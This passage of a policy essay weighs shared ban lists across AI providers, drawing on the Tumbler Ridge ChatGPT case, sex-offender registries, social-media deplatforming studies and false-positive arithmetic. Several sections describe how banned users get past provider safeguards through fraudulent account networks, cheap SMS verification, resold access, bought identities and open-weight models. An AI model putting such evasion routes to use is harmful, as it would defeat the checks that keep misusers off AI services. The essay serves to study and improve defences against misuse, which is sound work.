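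These methods protect privacy but don't make matches more accurate. A banned person who uses a new email address gets a new code, and someone who inherits a banned person's phone number gets that person's code.

Exact matching also doesn't work for faces, because two photographs of the same person never produce identical measurements. Software calculates how similar two faces are and counts them as a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers but misses more people who have aged or were photographed in bad light. The software compares each new customer with every face on the list, so the risk of a false match grows as the list gets longer.

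### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account without contacting the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated February 26, 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

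Lawsuits by victims and their families give a different account of that decision. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged her a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part, and denied that public relations played any role. The claim that employees disagreed about calling the police has better support, since the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that some safety staff wanted to call them (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

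After the ban, Van Rootselaar began using a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban, including those banned over violence, missed her. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen others were injured. OpenAI found the second account after the police named her, and shared it with them.

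It is still unclear why the system failed. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones* who has read large parts of both accounts, told Vennavally-Rao in September that OpenAI would not say whether its software had ever flagged the second account. The families dispute that she had to get past any safeguards. Futurism reported that the first lawsuits accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about what it did to keep her off ChatGPT. NeuronFeed, a news site, reported that the suits also allege OpenAI sent her instructions for opening a new account. No court has ruled on these claims.

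O'Leary's letter promised several changes:

- OpenAI would keep revising its criteria for calling the police. It had already loosened them, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the June account.
- It would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their own area.
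- OpenAI would improve its detection of returning users, giving priority to the most dangerous, and regularly review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the news that OpenAI would now report such an account "cold comfort" for the families, the Associated Press reported.

*Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the first seven lawsuits came in April 2026, a week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Thirty people who were at the school sued in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits and said it had walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The province sued later that month.

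By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California rule that therapists must protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

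### What a shared list could have changed

A shared ban list would not have exposed the second ChatGPT account, because OpenAI already had all its own information about the first account and still failed to connect the two. If Van Rootselaar had gone to another company instead, that company would have had even less information.

OpenAI found the second account once it had her name, so checking her name against an identity document when she opened each account would probably have revealed the connection months earlier. This is an inference, since O'Leary doesn't explain how the name led OpenAI to the account.

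OpenAI had decided that her case didn't justify calling the police, so a shared list limited to the most serious confirmed cases, like Uber and Lyft's, might have left her out. A list broad enough to include her would also contain many people who write about violence and never attack anyone.

Even a ban that kept her off every chatbot would have prevented the attack only if chatbots contributed to it, as the families allege. A call to the police could have done more, because officers had already dealt with her over her mental health and could have visited her home.

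Sharing a confidential warning might have helped indirectly by prompting another provider to check its own service. If that provider had found similar conversations, it would have had stronger grounds for calling the police than either company had alone. That depends on her using a second provider and on that provider recognizing her.

### Registrants with missing addresses

Police have trouble keeping registry entries accurate, even though registrants must report changes under threat of prison. In 2013 the US Supreme Court repeated an estimate that authorities had in effect lost track of 100,000 sex offenders. Levenson (2013) criticized the court in *Knowing the Numbers* for relying on inaccurate data. Counts from individual states are more reliable. The Massachusetts auditor found in 2017 that the state's registry had no current address for more than 1,700 offenders.

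A registrant whose address is missing may be hiding, but they may also be homeless, move often or misunderstand the rules, or officials may have been slow to update the entry.

People who fail to register don't seem to be much more dangerous than those who comply. In a 2010 study, Levenson, Letourneau and two colleagues compared the two groups among 2,970 sex offenders in South Carolina. About 11% of those who had failed to register went on to commit another known sex crime, against 9% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

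An AI provider that catches someone evading a ban should therefore hesitate to conclude that the person is dangerous. A translator banned for one phishing email may open a new account because they need it for work. The comparison with registrants is imperfect, since a registrant can break the rules by forgetting a deadline, while a banned user has to decide to open another account. Still, how the person used the new account is better evidence of danger than the fact that they opened it.

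### New York's list of online identities

The closest precedent for matching banned users across companies is New York's 2008 e-STOP law. It requires registered sex offenders to give the state all their email addresses, screen names and other online identifiers. The state passes the list to social networks, which can remove the people on it or refuse to let them join.

Social networks had already been trying to find registrants by name. MySpace, then one of the largest, had blocked about 90,000 across the country by February 2009. Officials suspected that it was finding only a fraction of them, because many profiles didn't use real names, according to the Associated Press' *Swanson joins call for names of sex offenders using MySpace* (2007).

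Matching by name also took a lot of work. *NY Sex Offenders Purged from Facebook, MySpace* (Caruso, 2009) reported that some states faxed their lists to Facebook, and that MySpace had investigators working around the clock checking that matches were the right people. The checks didn't always work. Crime Library describes a student whom the software confused with an offender of the same name whose birthday was two days and two years from hers. The two women lived in different states and looked nothing alike. Sentinel, which made the software, said it had a review process for such errors.

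Email addresses made registrants easier to identify, and the first results came in December 2009. Facebook had closed 3,410 accounts belonging to 2,782 registrants, according to *Facebook, MySpace ban New York sex offenders* (2009), so counting accounts would have overstated the number of people by 23%. Facebook and MySpace had removed 3,533 people in total.

About 25,000 registrants had to report their identifiers, but only 8,100 had done so. The networks removed 44% of those who had reported something, which was only 14% of everyone the law covered. Some of the others may have had nothing to report. But registrants who wanted to contact children online had the strongest reason to leave out an address, so the list was probably least complete for them.

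Other networks joined later, and by April 2010 sites including MyLife, Tagged and hi5 had removed accounts of at least 4,336 registrants, according to *NY's e-STOP law* (Collier, 2010). *Senator Nozzolio Announces E-Stop Law Leads to Removal* (Nozzolio, 2011) put the total a year later at more than 24,000 accounts and profiles. Nozzolio, who had led the fight for the law in the state senate, called it one of the nation's most effective internet safety laws.

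The removals alone don't justify that claim, because none of these figures shows how many of the removed people had contacted a child, how many opened new accounts, or whether abuse declined. Collier wrote at the time that she wasn't sure how much the law protected anyone. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group that has opposed such restrictions, argued that police stings and sweeps of social networks had found few registrants committing crimes. AI companies could make the same mistake by presenting the number of matches on a shared list as a measure of harm prevented.

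A federal court also stopped New York from using e-STOP to ban people on supervised release from all social media if they hadn't used the internet in their crimes, according to NYCLU's *Federal Court Enjoins Enforcement of Social Media Ban*.

Congress passed a national version, the *Keeping the Internet Devoid of Sexual Predators Act of 2008* (KIDS Act), in October 2008. Its section in the U.S. Code, *Checking system for social networking websites*, requires the attorney general to run a secure system that lets social networks compare their users' identifiers with those on the national registry. More than a year later, the Justice Department was still working out the details.

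The act has two features that AI companies could copy. Under the U.S. Code, a network that uses the system must let as few employees as possible see the matching identifiers. Websites can also decline to use the system without penalty. Voluntary use makes such a system easier to start but leaves the weakest-link problem unsolved.

### What it costs to come back

Losing an account is a minor setback for an organized group. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes a letter in which Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent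 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.

These numbers come from Anthropic, which wants the government to act against such copying. They describe the largest operations it found, so they don't indicate how often an ordinary banned user returns. But they show that banning accounts one at a time barely slows a group that has thousands.

Phone checks add little to the cost. Researchers at the University of Cambridge run an index of what sellers charge to pass the text-message check on a new account at hundreds of online services. In the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.26 with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. At the American price, phone checks for 20,000 accounts would cost about $5,200.

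Many banned people who want to use a model don't need their own account because they can buy access from a reseller. The identity software company Okta found services offering AI access for 70% to 90% less than the official price. A banned user could therefore pay $2 to $6 for a subscription that officially costs $20. One of these services had 881 users.

Resold access has drawbacks besides its price, which make a ban more of a nuisance. It can stop without warning when the provider closes the underlying accounts. The reseller can read everything the customer types, and may supply a cheaper model than it advertises. One seller Okta came across, who offered an account at an AI video service for $40, had a history of cheating customers.

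*Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (Vedomosti, 2026), an article in a Russian business newspaper, reports that buyers of unofficial access to Claude have brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion. It describes middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts. If the estimate is roughly right, this trade earns the provider money as well as causing it problems, which weakens the financial incentive to stop it.

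Resale also makes it harder to know whom to ban, because hundreds of customers may use the same accounts. Some may not know which model they are using. In September, Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of passing their customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presenting the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

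In other cases the account is real but someone other than its owner is using it. In August 2026 Anthropic locked some customers out because malware had stolen their login sessions, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*. If a provider bans such an account for misuse and shares the owner's email address, other companies will turn away the victim while the thief moves on to another account.

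### What identity checks add and what they cost

Identity checks make it harder for a banned person to return, because few people have more than one or two passports. If every provider checked every customer's documents against a shared list, someone would need 20,000 identities to run 20,000 accounts.

Even then, matching would not be automatic. A renewed passport usually has a new number, and a driver's license has a different number from a passport, so companies would often have to compare names and dates of birth. That is how MySpace's software confused a student with a sex offender. Companies could also compare faces, but they would then have to store or share facial data.

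Criminals can also obtain other people's identities. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a trade that includes identity brokers and exploits people who provide their biometric data. Verification makes fraudulent accounts more expensive but doesn't guarantee that the verified person is the user. When a company discovers misuse, the name it adds to the shared list may belong to someone who sold a face scan for a little money.

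For everyone else, the main risk is a leak. One example is the exposed files connected with Anthropic's verification partner. In another, the chat service Discord announced in October 2025 that hackers who broke into an outside company's customer-support system may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent in the documents to appeal decisions about their age. A provider that checks all its customers would collect documents from millions of innocent people in order to recognize a small number who have misused AI.

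Some people can't pass the checks. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Many others have a document that a provider won't accept, such as the temporary papers Anthropic rejects. A strict rule would exclude all of them from AI services as completely as a ban would.

A provider could limit the harm by asking for documents only from customers who want its most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced help with hacking or biology. People without documents could then still use a chatbot for schoolwork or letters. But the provider would reliably recognize banned people only when they asked for those capabilities, and Van Rootselaar used an ordinary ChatGPT account.

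## Where excluded people go

When a company recognizes a banned person and refuses them an account, it keeps that person from misusing its models. Whether that protects any victims depends on what the person does next. They might give up, or they might try a provider that doesn't check, rent access from a reseller, or download a model and run it themselves.

In the experience of police forces, social networks and employers, many excluded people give up, and those who go elsewhere tend to be the most committed. People who misuse AI can find a substitute unusually easily, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

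### Displacement and the spread of benefits

Displacement is the shift of harmful activity elsewhere when one route is blocked. Criminologists call the opposite effect *diffusion of benefits*. CREST, a British center for security research, defines it as a fall in crime at nearby places and times that a preventive measure didn't target. If one parking garage installs cameras, for instance, thieves who aren't sure which garages have them may avoid the whole street.

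The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder in a particular setting through measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. They found 102 evaluations that let them look for side effects, and these contained 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. Where crime moved, the amount was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

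The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that these figures are only a general guide, since the reviewers counted any result "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The figures also don't transfer well to AI, because a fraudster can paste the same prompt into another chatbot in a minute, while a burglar has to find a new street and learn the routines of the people who live there.

The share of blocked harm that happens anyway (d in the earlier formula for ban lists) depends on how much activity moves and how harmful it is when it gets there:

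harm avoided = B − B × m × h = B × (1 − m × h)

- B is the harm that the ban blocks.
- m is the share of the blocked activity that moves somewhere else.
- h is how harmful that activity is at its destination, compared with how harmful it would have been at the original service.

Suppose a company's bans stop 100 frauds a month that would each have cost victims $1,000, so B is $100,000. If 60% of the frauds move to a weaker model and do 70% as much damage there, the displaced harm is $42,000 and the bans reduce total harm by $58,000. But if nobody monitors the new model, each fraud may run for longer. If the average damage rises to 1.8 times the original, the displaced harm is $108,000 and the bans increase total harm by $8,000.

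When 60% of the activity moves, a ban backfires only if h is above about 1.67. If people move to several destinations, the total is the sum of m × h across them. Any diffusion of benefits is an additional effect.

### Keeping registrants away from schools

Residence restrictions are the registry system's most direct attempt to exclude people. They typically bar registrants from living within 500 to 2,500 feet of schools, parks or daycare centers, on the theory that distance from children reduces opportunities to offend.

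Minnesota officials checked whether such a rule would have helped. Of 3,166 sex offenders released in the state between 1990 and 2002, 224 were back in prison for another sex crime by 2006, according to Criminal Legal News. The Minnesota Department of Corrections examined how and where each of the 224 had reached the victim:

- In 79 cases, the offender had established direct contact with the victim.
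- In 28 of those 79, the contact took place within a mile of the offender's home.
- In 16 of those 28, the victim was a juvenile.
- In none of those 16 did the contact happen near a school, park or other prohibited place. The victims were mostly neighbors, whom the offender typically approached with a ruse.

The department concluded that a residence restriction would probably not have deterred any of the 224 offenses. *Does Residential Proximity Matter?*, by Duwe, Donnay and Tewksbury, is the journal version of the analysis. The analysis covers only crimes that sent someone back to prison, so it can't rule out an effect on unreported crimes. But it shows that the rule targeted a kind of crime these offenders rarely committed.

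In *Residential Proximity to Schools and Daycares*, Zandbergen, Levenson and Hart matched Florida sex offenders who had reoffended between 2004 and 2006 with similar offenders who hadn't, 330 people in all. They found virtually no relationship between reoffending and how close the offenders lived to schools or daycare centers.

The restrictions affect where registrants live. In a dense city, a ban on living within 2,500 feet of any school or park can rule out most of the housing. According to a study quoted by Prison Legal News, the restrictions increase "homelessness, transience, and instability", which makes registry addresses less useful to the police. According to the National Institute of Justice, people without stable housing are more likely to reoffend and to abscond, or drop out of contact with their supervising officers.

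Prescott and Rockoff found no sign that registration made offenders target strangers instead of acquaintances. Residence restrictions, however, displace registrants from places where officers can find them to places where officers can't. AI providers face the same problem when they close an account they have been watching.

### What happened after bans on social networks

Online bans resemble AI bans more closely than residence restrictions do. A company imposes an online ban based on its own findings, and the banned person can open a different website in seconds.

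Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that Reddit had shut out. One was The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other was Incels, an anti-feminist forum for "involuntary celibates". Both set up their own websites. The researchers compared activity on Reddit in the 120 days before the move with activity on the new site in the 120 days after it. They fitted a straight line to each period and measured the jump between the two lines:

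| Change, as a share of the average before the move | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
| Active users per day | −65% | −116% |
| Newcomers per day | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

Two of the drops exceed 100% because the Incels forum had been growing, so the trend line for the earlier period was heading well above that period's average.

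Posts per user rose after the bans, as the last row shows, because less active members did not move to the new site, not because the bans made people more active. The researchers found 8,651 users of The_Donald and 286 users of Incels who had kept the same username on the new site. On average, the users from The_Donald posted 43% less than before, and those from Incels posted 31% less.

Among The_Donald's posts about its favorite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42% right after the move. The Incels forum showed no significant change. About 45% of The_Donald's posting moved (m) and it was about 1.42 times as toxic (h), so the formula gives a rough m × h of 0.64, which means the ban avoided about a third of the harm.

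That estimate assumes that nobody went anywhere except the new website. A later study, *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023), dropped this assumption and got a less favorable result. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, on January 11, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler stayed offline until February 25. The study used panels of Americans who let the Nielsen Company track their computers or phones for payment. It compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram.

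On computers, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, while the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9 points. On phones, the first fell by 17.6 points and the second rose by 15.9. The change across all fringe sites combined was small and not statistically significant, so m was near 1.

The Parler study used Nielsen panels that covered ten other sites and included people who only read, whereas the Reddit study covered only those who posted on one new site. Parler's users also lost their network at a time of extreme political excitement, when several similar networks were available. An AI user who loses access to one chatbot likewise has several close substitutes.

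Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts in January 2021, after the January 6 riot. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) studied the effect with a panel of nearly 600,000 American users. The 1,361 panel members who lost their accounts had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. People who had followed them shared less misinformation after the bans.

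The researchers couldn't tell how much of the decline on Twitter the bans had caused, because so much else changed after January 6. Horta Ribeiro told Miller and Hendrix in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (2024) that a rise on other platforms might have offset the decline. Other Twitter users may also have filled the gap. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that right-wing influencers and commentators accounted for a larger share of content after the bans.

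What excluded people can do in a new place matters as much as how many of them go there. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compares 12 million tweets with 15 million posts on Gettr, a network that attracted many people banned from Twitter. The banned users were five times as active on Gettr as those who still had a Twitter account. But people with accounts on both networks were more toxic on Twitter, where they could find opponents to abuse.

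Harassment and propaganda need an audience, and a social media ban takes that audience away. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) studied 165 bans of 101 influencers and estimated that, after a year, Google searches for the banned person had fallen by 63% and Wikipedia views by 43%. Banning a phisher from a chatbot doesn't protect victims in the same way, because they were never on the AI service and the phisher can still email them text written by another model. The social media studies therefore probably make AI bans look more effective than they are.

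### Who leaves, and who arrives

The largest joint effort to shut people out targeted Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organize harassment campaigns. In late 2022, several internet companies, including some of the biggest network operators, stopped serving it one after another. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson had already been collecting the forum's posts for years, so *No Easy Way Out* (2023) could trace what happened day by day.

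The forum went silent for a week in September and another in October. Discussion moved to Telegram, where it at times exceeded the forum's usual volume, and returned as soon as the site did. Afterwards, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, compared with half of the core members. The forum's main rival saw no significant increase.

Halving a harassment forum has some value, but the people who stayed were disproportionately those who caused the trouble, and the campaigners had moved on within weeks. Vu and colleagues doubt that such efforts can achieve much more unless someone also stops the forum's operators, for example by arresting them. They point to similar results in criminal markets. After the FBI closed the drug market Silk Road, trade spread across several smaller markets. Police action against services that knock websites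 offline for a fee reduced attacks sharply, but only for a short time.

Bans can also harm the places that excluded people move to. Voat, a copy of Reddit with looser rules, took in users after several of Reddit's bans. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) counted 180 posts and other interactions in the 90 days before Reddit banned FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking overweight people, and 46,750 in the 90 days after. The study didn't match individual users, so some of the newcomers may not have come from Reddit. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examined six Voat forums on harmless subjects such as gaming and funny pictures. Toxicity in them doubled over the years of Reddit's bans. Few newcomers became central members, but there were too many of them for the existing users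 to influence.

Voat was much smaller than Reddit, so even a small part of Reddit's problem was a major problem for Voat. A small AI company with two people handling abuse could face the same difficulty if the large providers all excluded the same people at once.

There is also some evidence that a ban's benefits can spread beyond the banned forum. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that after Reddit banned two forums hostile to women, more of their members turned up in a forum for people trying to leave that movement. The interruption alone may be enough to prompt a few people to leave.

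### Financial advisers and police officers

Employers also exclude people, and two American studies have followed where they go.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 for *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a customer complaint that ended in a settlement. Around half of those caught lost their jobs. Roughly 44% of those who lost their jobs had a new one in the industry within a year, typically at a firm that paid less and already employed more people with misconduct records. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

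This happened even though the industry has a shared list. FINRA, the brokerage regulator, publishes advisers' disciplinary histories on a website that anyone can search for free. Some firms in this study saw the record, or could have, and hired the person anyway. They lacked a motive to act on the information, whereas supporters of voluntary sharing among AI companies assume that the companies with the weakest enforcement want to stop abusers and only lack information.

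In *The Wandering Officer* (2020), Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport studied three decades of records on about 98,000 Florida police officers. In an average year, just under 1,100 officers who had been fired were working for another agency in the state, about 3% of all officers there. The fired officers took a long time to find work and tended to end up at smaller agencies with less money. They were more likely to be fired or to face a complaint about their moral character than new recruits or veterans who had never been fired.

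The studies show that the risk ends up at the firms and agencies least able to be choosy about whom they hire, and with the customers and residents they serve. Neither study shows that the move made anyone behave worse, since people who lose a job over misconduct were riskier to begin with.

### Where a banned AI user can go

The main destinations differ in how good the model is and in who can still see the misuse:

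| Destination | Quality of the model | Who can see the misuse | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider that ignores other companies' bans | Anything up to the best available | That provider | The provider's own rules |
| A reseller | The same model as before, unless the reseller substitutes a cheaper one | The reseller, and the original provider without knowing who is typing | The original provider closing the reseller's accounts |
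| An open-weight model at a hosting company | Months behind the best | The hosting company, if it looks | The hosting company |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computer | Months behind, and further behind on ordinary hardware | Nobody | Almost nothing |

A cross-provider ban could still reach some people who switch to open-weight models. The strongest of these models are too large for a home computer, so most people who want one will rent it from a company that runs it for them. That company has accounts, payment details and the technical ability to scan prompts, so it could join a sharing arrangement like any other provider.

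Resellers are in one respect the least bad destination, because the provider still receives the requests. If a fraudster rents access to Claude, Anthropic no longer knows the person's identity or history, but its classifiers still check each prompt and the model can still refuse it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose score an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

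Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in October. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen, so the public scores may overstate how capable open-weight models are.

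If the gap stays at about three to seven months, someone whom every leading provider bans for five years will be able to use a model as good as the one they lost after about half a year. For the rest of the ban, they will stay a few months behind the best models.

Whether that matters depends on the task. Language models could write a convincing phishing email years ago, so h for phishing is close to 1. The gap matters more in a race, such as when attackers look for software flaws that defenders are trying to fix first. Even there, models that trail the best can do damage. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. This was a test, not evidence of real attacks, but many criminals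 could afford $1,000.

There is less evidence that misusers are adopting open-weight models than that they could. In February 2025, OpenAI described banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The tool appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Its makers had chosen Llama before OpenAI banned them, so the ban didn't cause that choice, but they already had another model to use. A provider sees only the work a group does on its own service, so it can't easily count the people who have left.

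### A weaker tool or a visible user?

The case for exclusion is that it makes misuse harder to continue. Most people who misuse AI are probably more like the casual users of Kiwi Farms than the core members, and a refused account may be enough to stop them. Those who persist have to find a substitute, pay for it and get used to it. Resellers cheat customers, and a cheaper model makes more mistakes in long or difficult work. The ban has reduced harm as long as m × h is below 1, and for a teenager with a passing interest in malware, m × h may be close to 0.

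For professionals, m is likely to be close to 1. While a malware developer keeps using ChatGPT, OpenAI can refuse the worst requests, learn the developer's methods, warn possible victims and, if someone's life is at risk, call the police. It loses these options if it closes the account and the developer downloads a model instead. Officers similarly lose track of registrants who abscond because of housing rules.

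In the worked example, closing the fraudsters' accounts avoided 58% of the harm. By that rough measure, leaving them open under close watch would be better only if monitoring stopped more than 58%. That is hard to achieve, and it gets harder over time because a fraudster who notices that requests keep failing will leave anyway. A company that knowingly keeps serving a criminal also shares responsibility for whatever its monitoring misses.

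Banning someone is a better default than continuing to watch them, which makes sense mainly during a short investigation into an organized group. The argument for a ban is stronger when the person's alternatives are weaker, which favors cutting people off from the newest capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking. For phishing and other misuse that an old model handles just as well, a ban shared by every provider does little more than inconvenience the person.

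If a case is serious enough for the police, the provider should call them before it closes the account. After that, it will probably learn nothing more about what the user is planning.

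## Wrongful bans and what sharing does to them

A cross-provider ban can be hardest on people who did nothing wrong. Professional fraudsters expect bans, so they keep spare accounts and know where to rent more. A nurse who is banned for asking which drug doses are fatal probably has only one account, in her own name.

There could be many wrongful bans. Human review removes most of a detector's false positives, but a shared list collects the remaining ones from every company and extends each wrongful ban to all the companies that use the list.

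### Why rare misuse makes false positives common

A hypothetical provider has a million users, 100 of whom are serious misusers. Its detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 misusers and about 1,000 innocent people, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

Suppose that a reviewer then reads each flagged conversation, confirms 95% of the misusers and clears 95% of the innocent people. A second reviewer, who is equally accurate and judges independently, could check the cases that remain:

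| Stage | Misusers | Innocent people | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Confirmed by one reviewer | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Confirmed by two reviewers | 81 | 3 | 97% |

One review helps a lot, but more than a third of the people banned after it are still innocent. Real reviewers may do worse, because they read the same text as the software and can misread it in the same way. A professional security tester, for example, asks many of the same questions as a criminal hacker. If the first reviewer clears only 80% of the innocent people, 200 of them lose their accounts and just 30% of the bans are correct.

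A much smaller share of flags are wrong when violations are common. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That is a share of revenue, not of users, but if 5% of the million users broke the rules, the same detector would flag 45,000 violators and 950 innocent people. About 98% of its flags would be correct before anyone reviewed them.

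Companies are therefore most likely to be wrong about the rarest and most serious kinds of misuse, which are also the kinds people most want them to share information about.

### How sharing multiplies an error

Suppose the same million people use five providers, each with the detector and single reviewer described above, and the 100 misusers misuse all five services. Each provider bans about 86 misusers and 50 innocent people. If the providers make their mistakes independently, they wrongly ban about 250 different people, each of whom loses one of the five services.

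If every ban then spreads automatically, those 250 people lose all five services. Each provider benefits by also banning the 14 or so misusers it missed but another provider caught. But the combined list contains 100 misusers and 250 innocent people, so only 29% of its entries are correct, compared with 63% at each provider. The combined list is less accurate because the providers catch mostly the same misusers but wrongly ban different people.

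If all five providers made the same mistakes, the list would include only 50 innocent people, but agreement between providers would then add no evidence that a ban was correct.

Copying can also make a mistake look more certain. Suppose company A bans someone, company B copies the ban, and company C sees two bans. If B had investigated independently and been as accurate as the second reviewer in the table, C could be 97% confident. But B only copied A's decision, so C should still be only 63% confident. A might later reject the person's appeal partly because B has banned them too. Companies could prevent this by recording who made each finding and who copied it.

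The original finding may also be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company close an account if it suspects that the user "may have violated" the policy. That rule is sensible for a firm that has to stop an attack quickly, but another company that receives only the word "banned" can't tell whether the violation was proven or only suspected.

Being on a list can also generate new evidence against a person. In *Testimony in Opposition to House Bill 12*, Letourneau (2026) told Maryland legislators about a study of young people with sex offenses in one state. Those on the registry were more likely to face new charges, especially for minor offenses such as public order violations, but no more likely to be convicted. Letourneau thinks this is more likely because the police watched them more closely than because registration made them behave worse. An AI company that checks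 listed users ten times as often as others can expect roughly ten times as many false alarms per person, and might mistake these for repeat misuse.

### What the companies' figures show

Anthropic publishes the most useful figures on bans. For the first half of 2026, it reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares these figures with those it published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

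| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either increase. It may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. Not all bans are for misuse, so the mix could also have changed.

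Anthropic's published numbers don't show how many of its bans were wrong. It overturned 42,000 of 11.4 million bans on appeal, or about 0.4%, but that is the error rate only if every wrongly banned user appealed and reviewers judged every appeal correctly. If only a tenth of wrongly banned users appealed, and reviewers recognized the mistake in half of those cases, there would have been 840,000 wrongful bans, or about 7% of the total.

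Dividing by the number of appeals doesn't work either, because people who appeal aren't typical of banned users. Someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who opened 500 accounts to send spam. But an innocent user who can open an account with a competitor in five minutes may not bother. If bans applied everywhere, that user would have to appeal, so companies would need many more reviewers. Anthropic already gets about 2,200 appeals a day.

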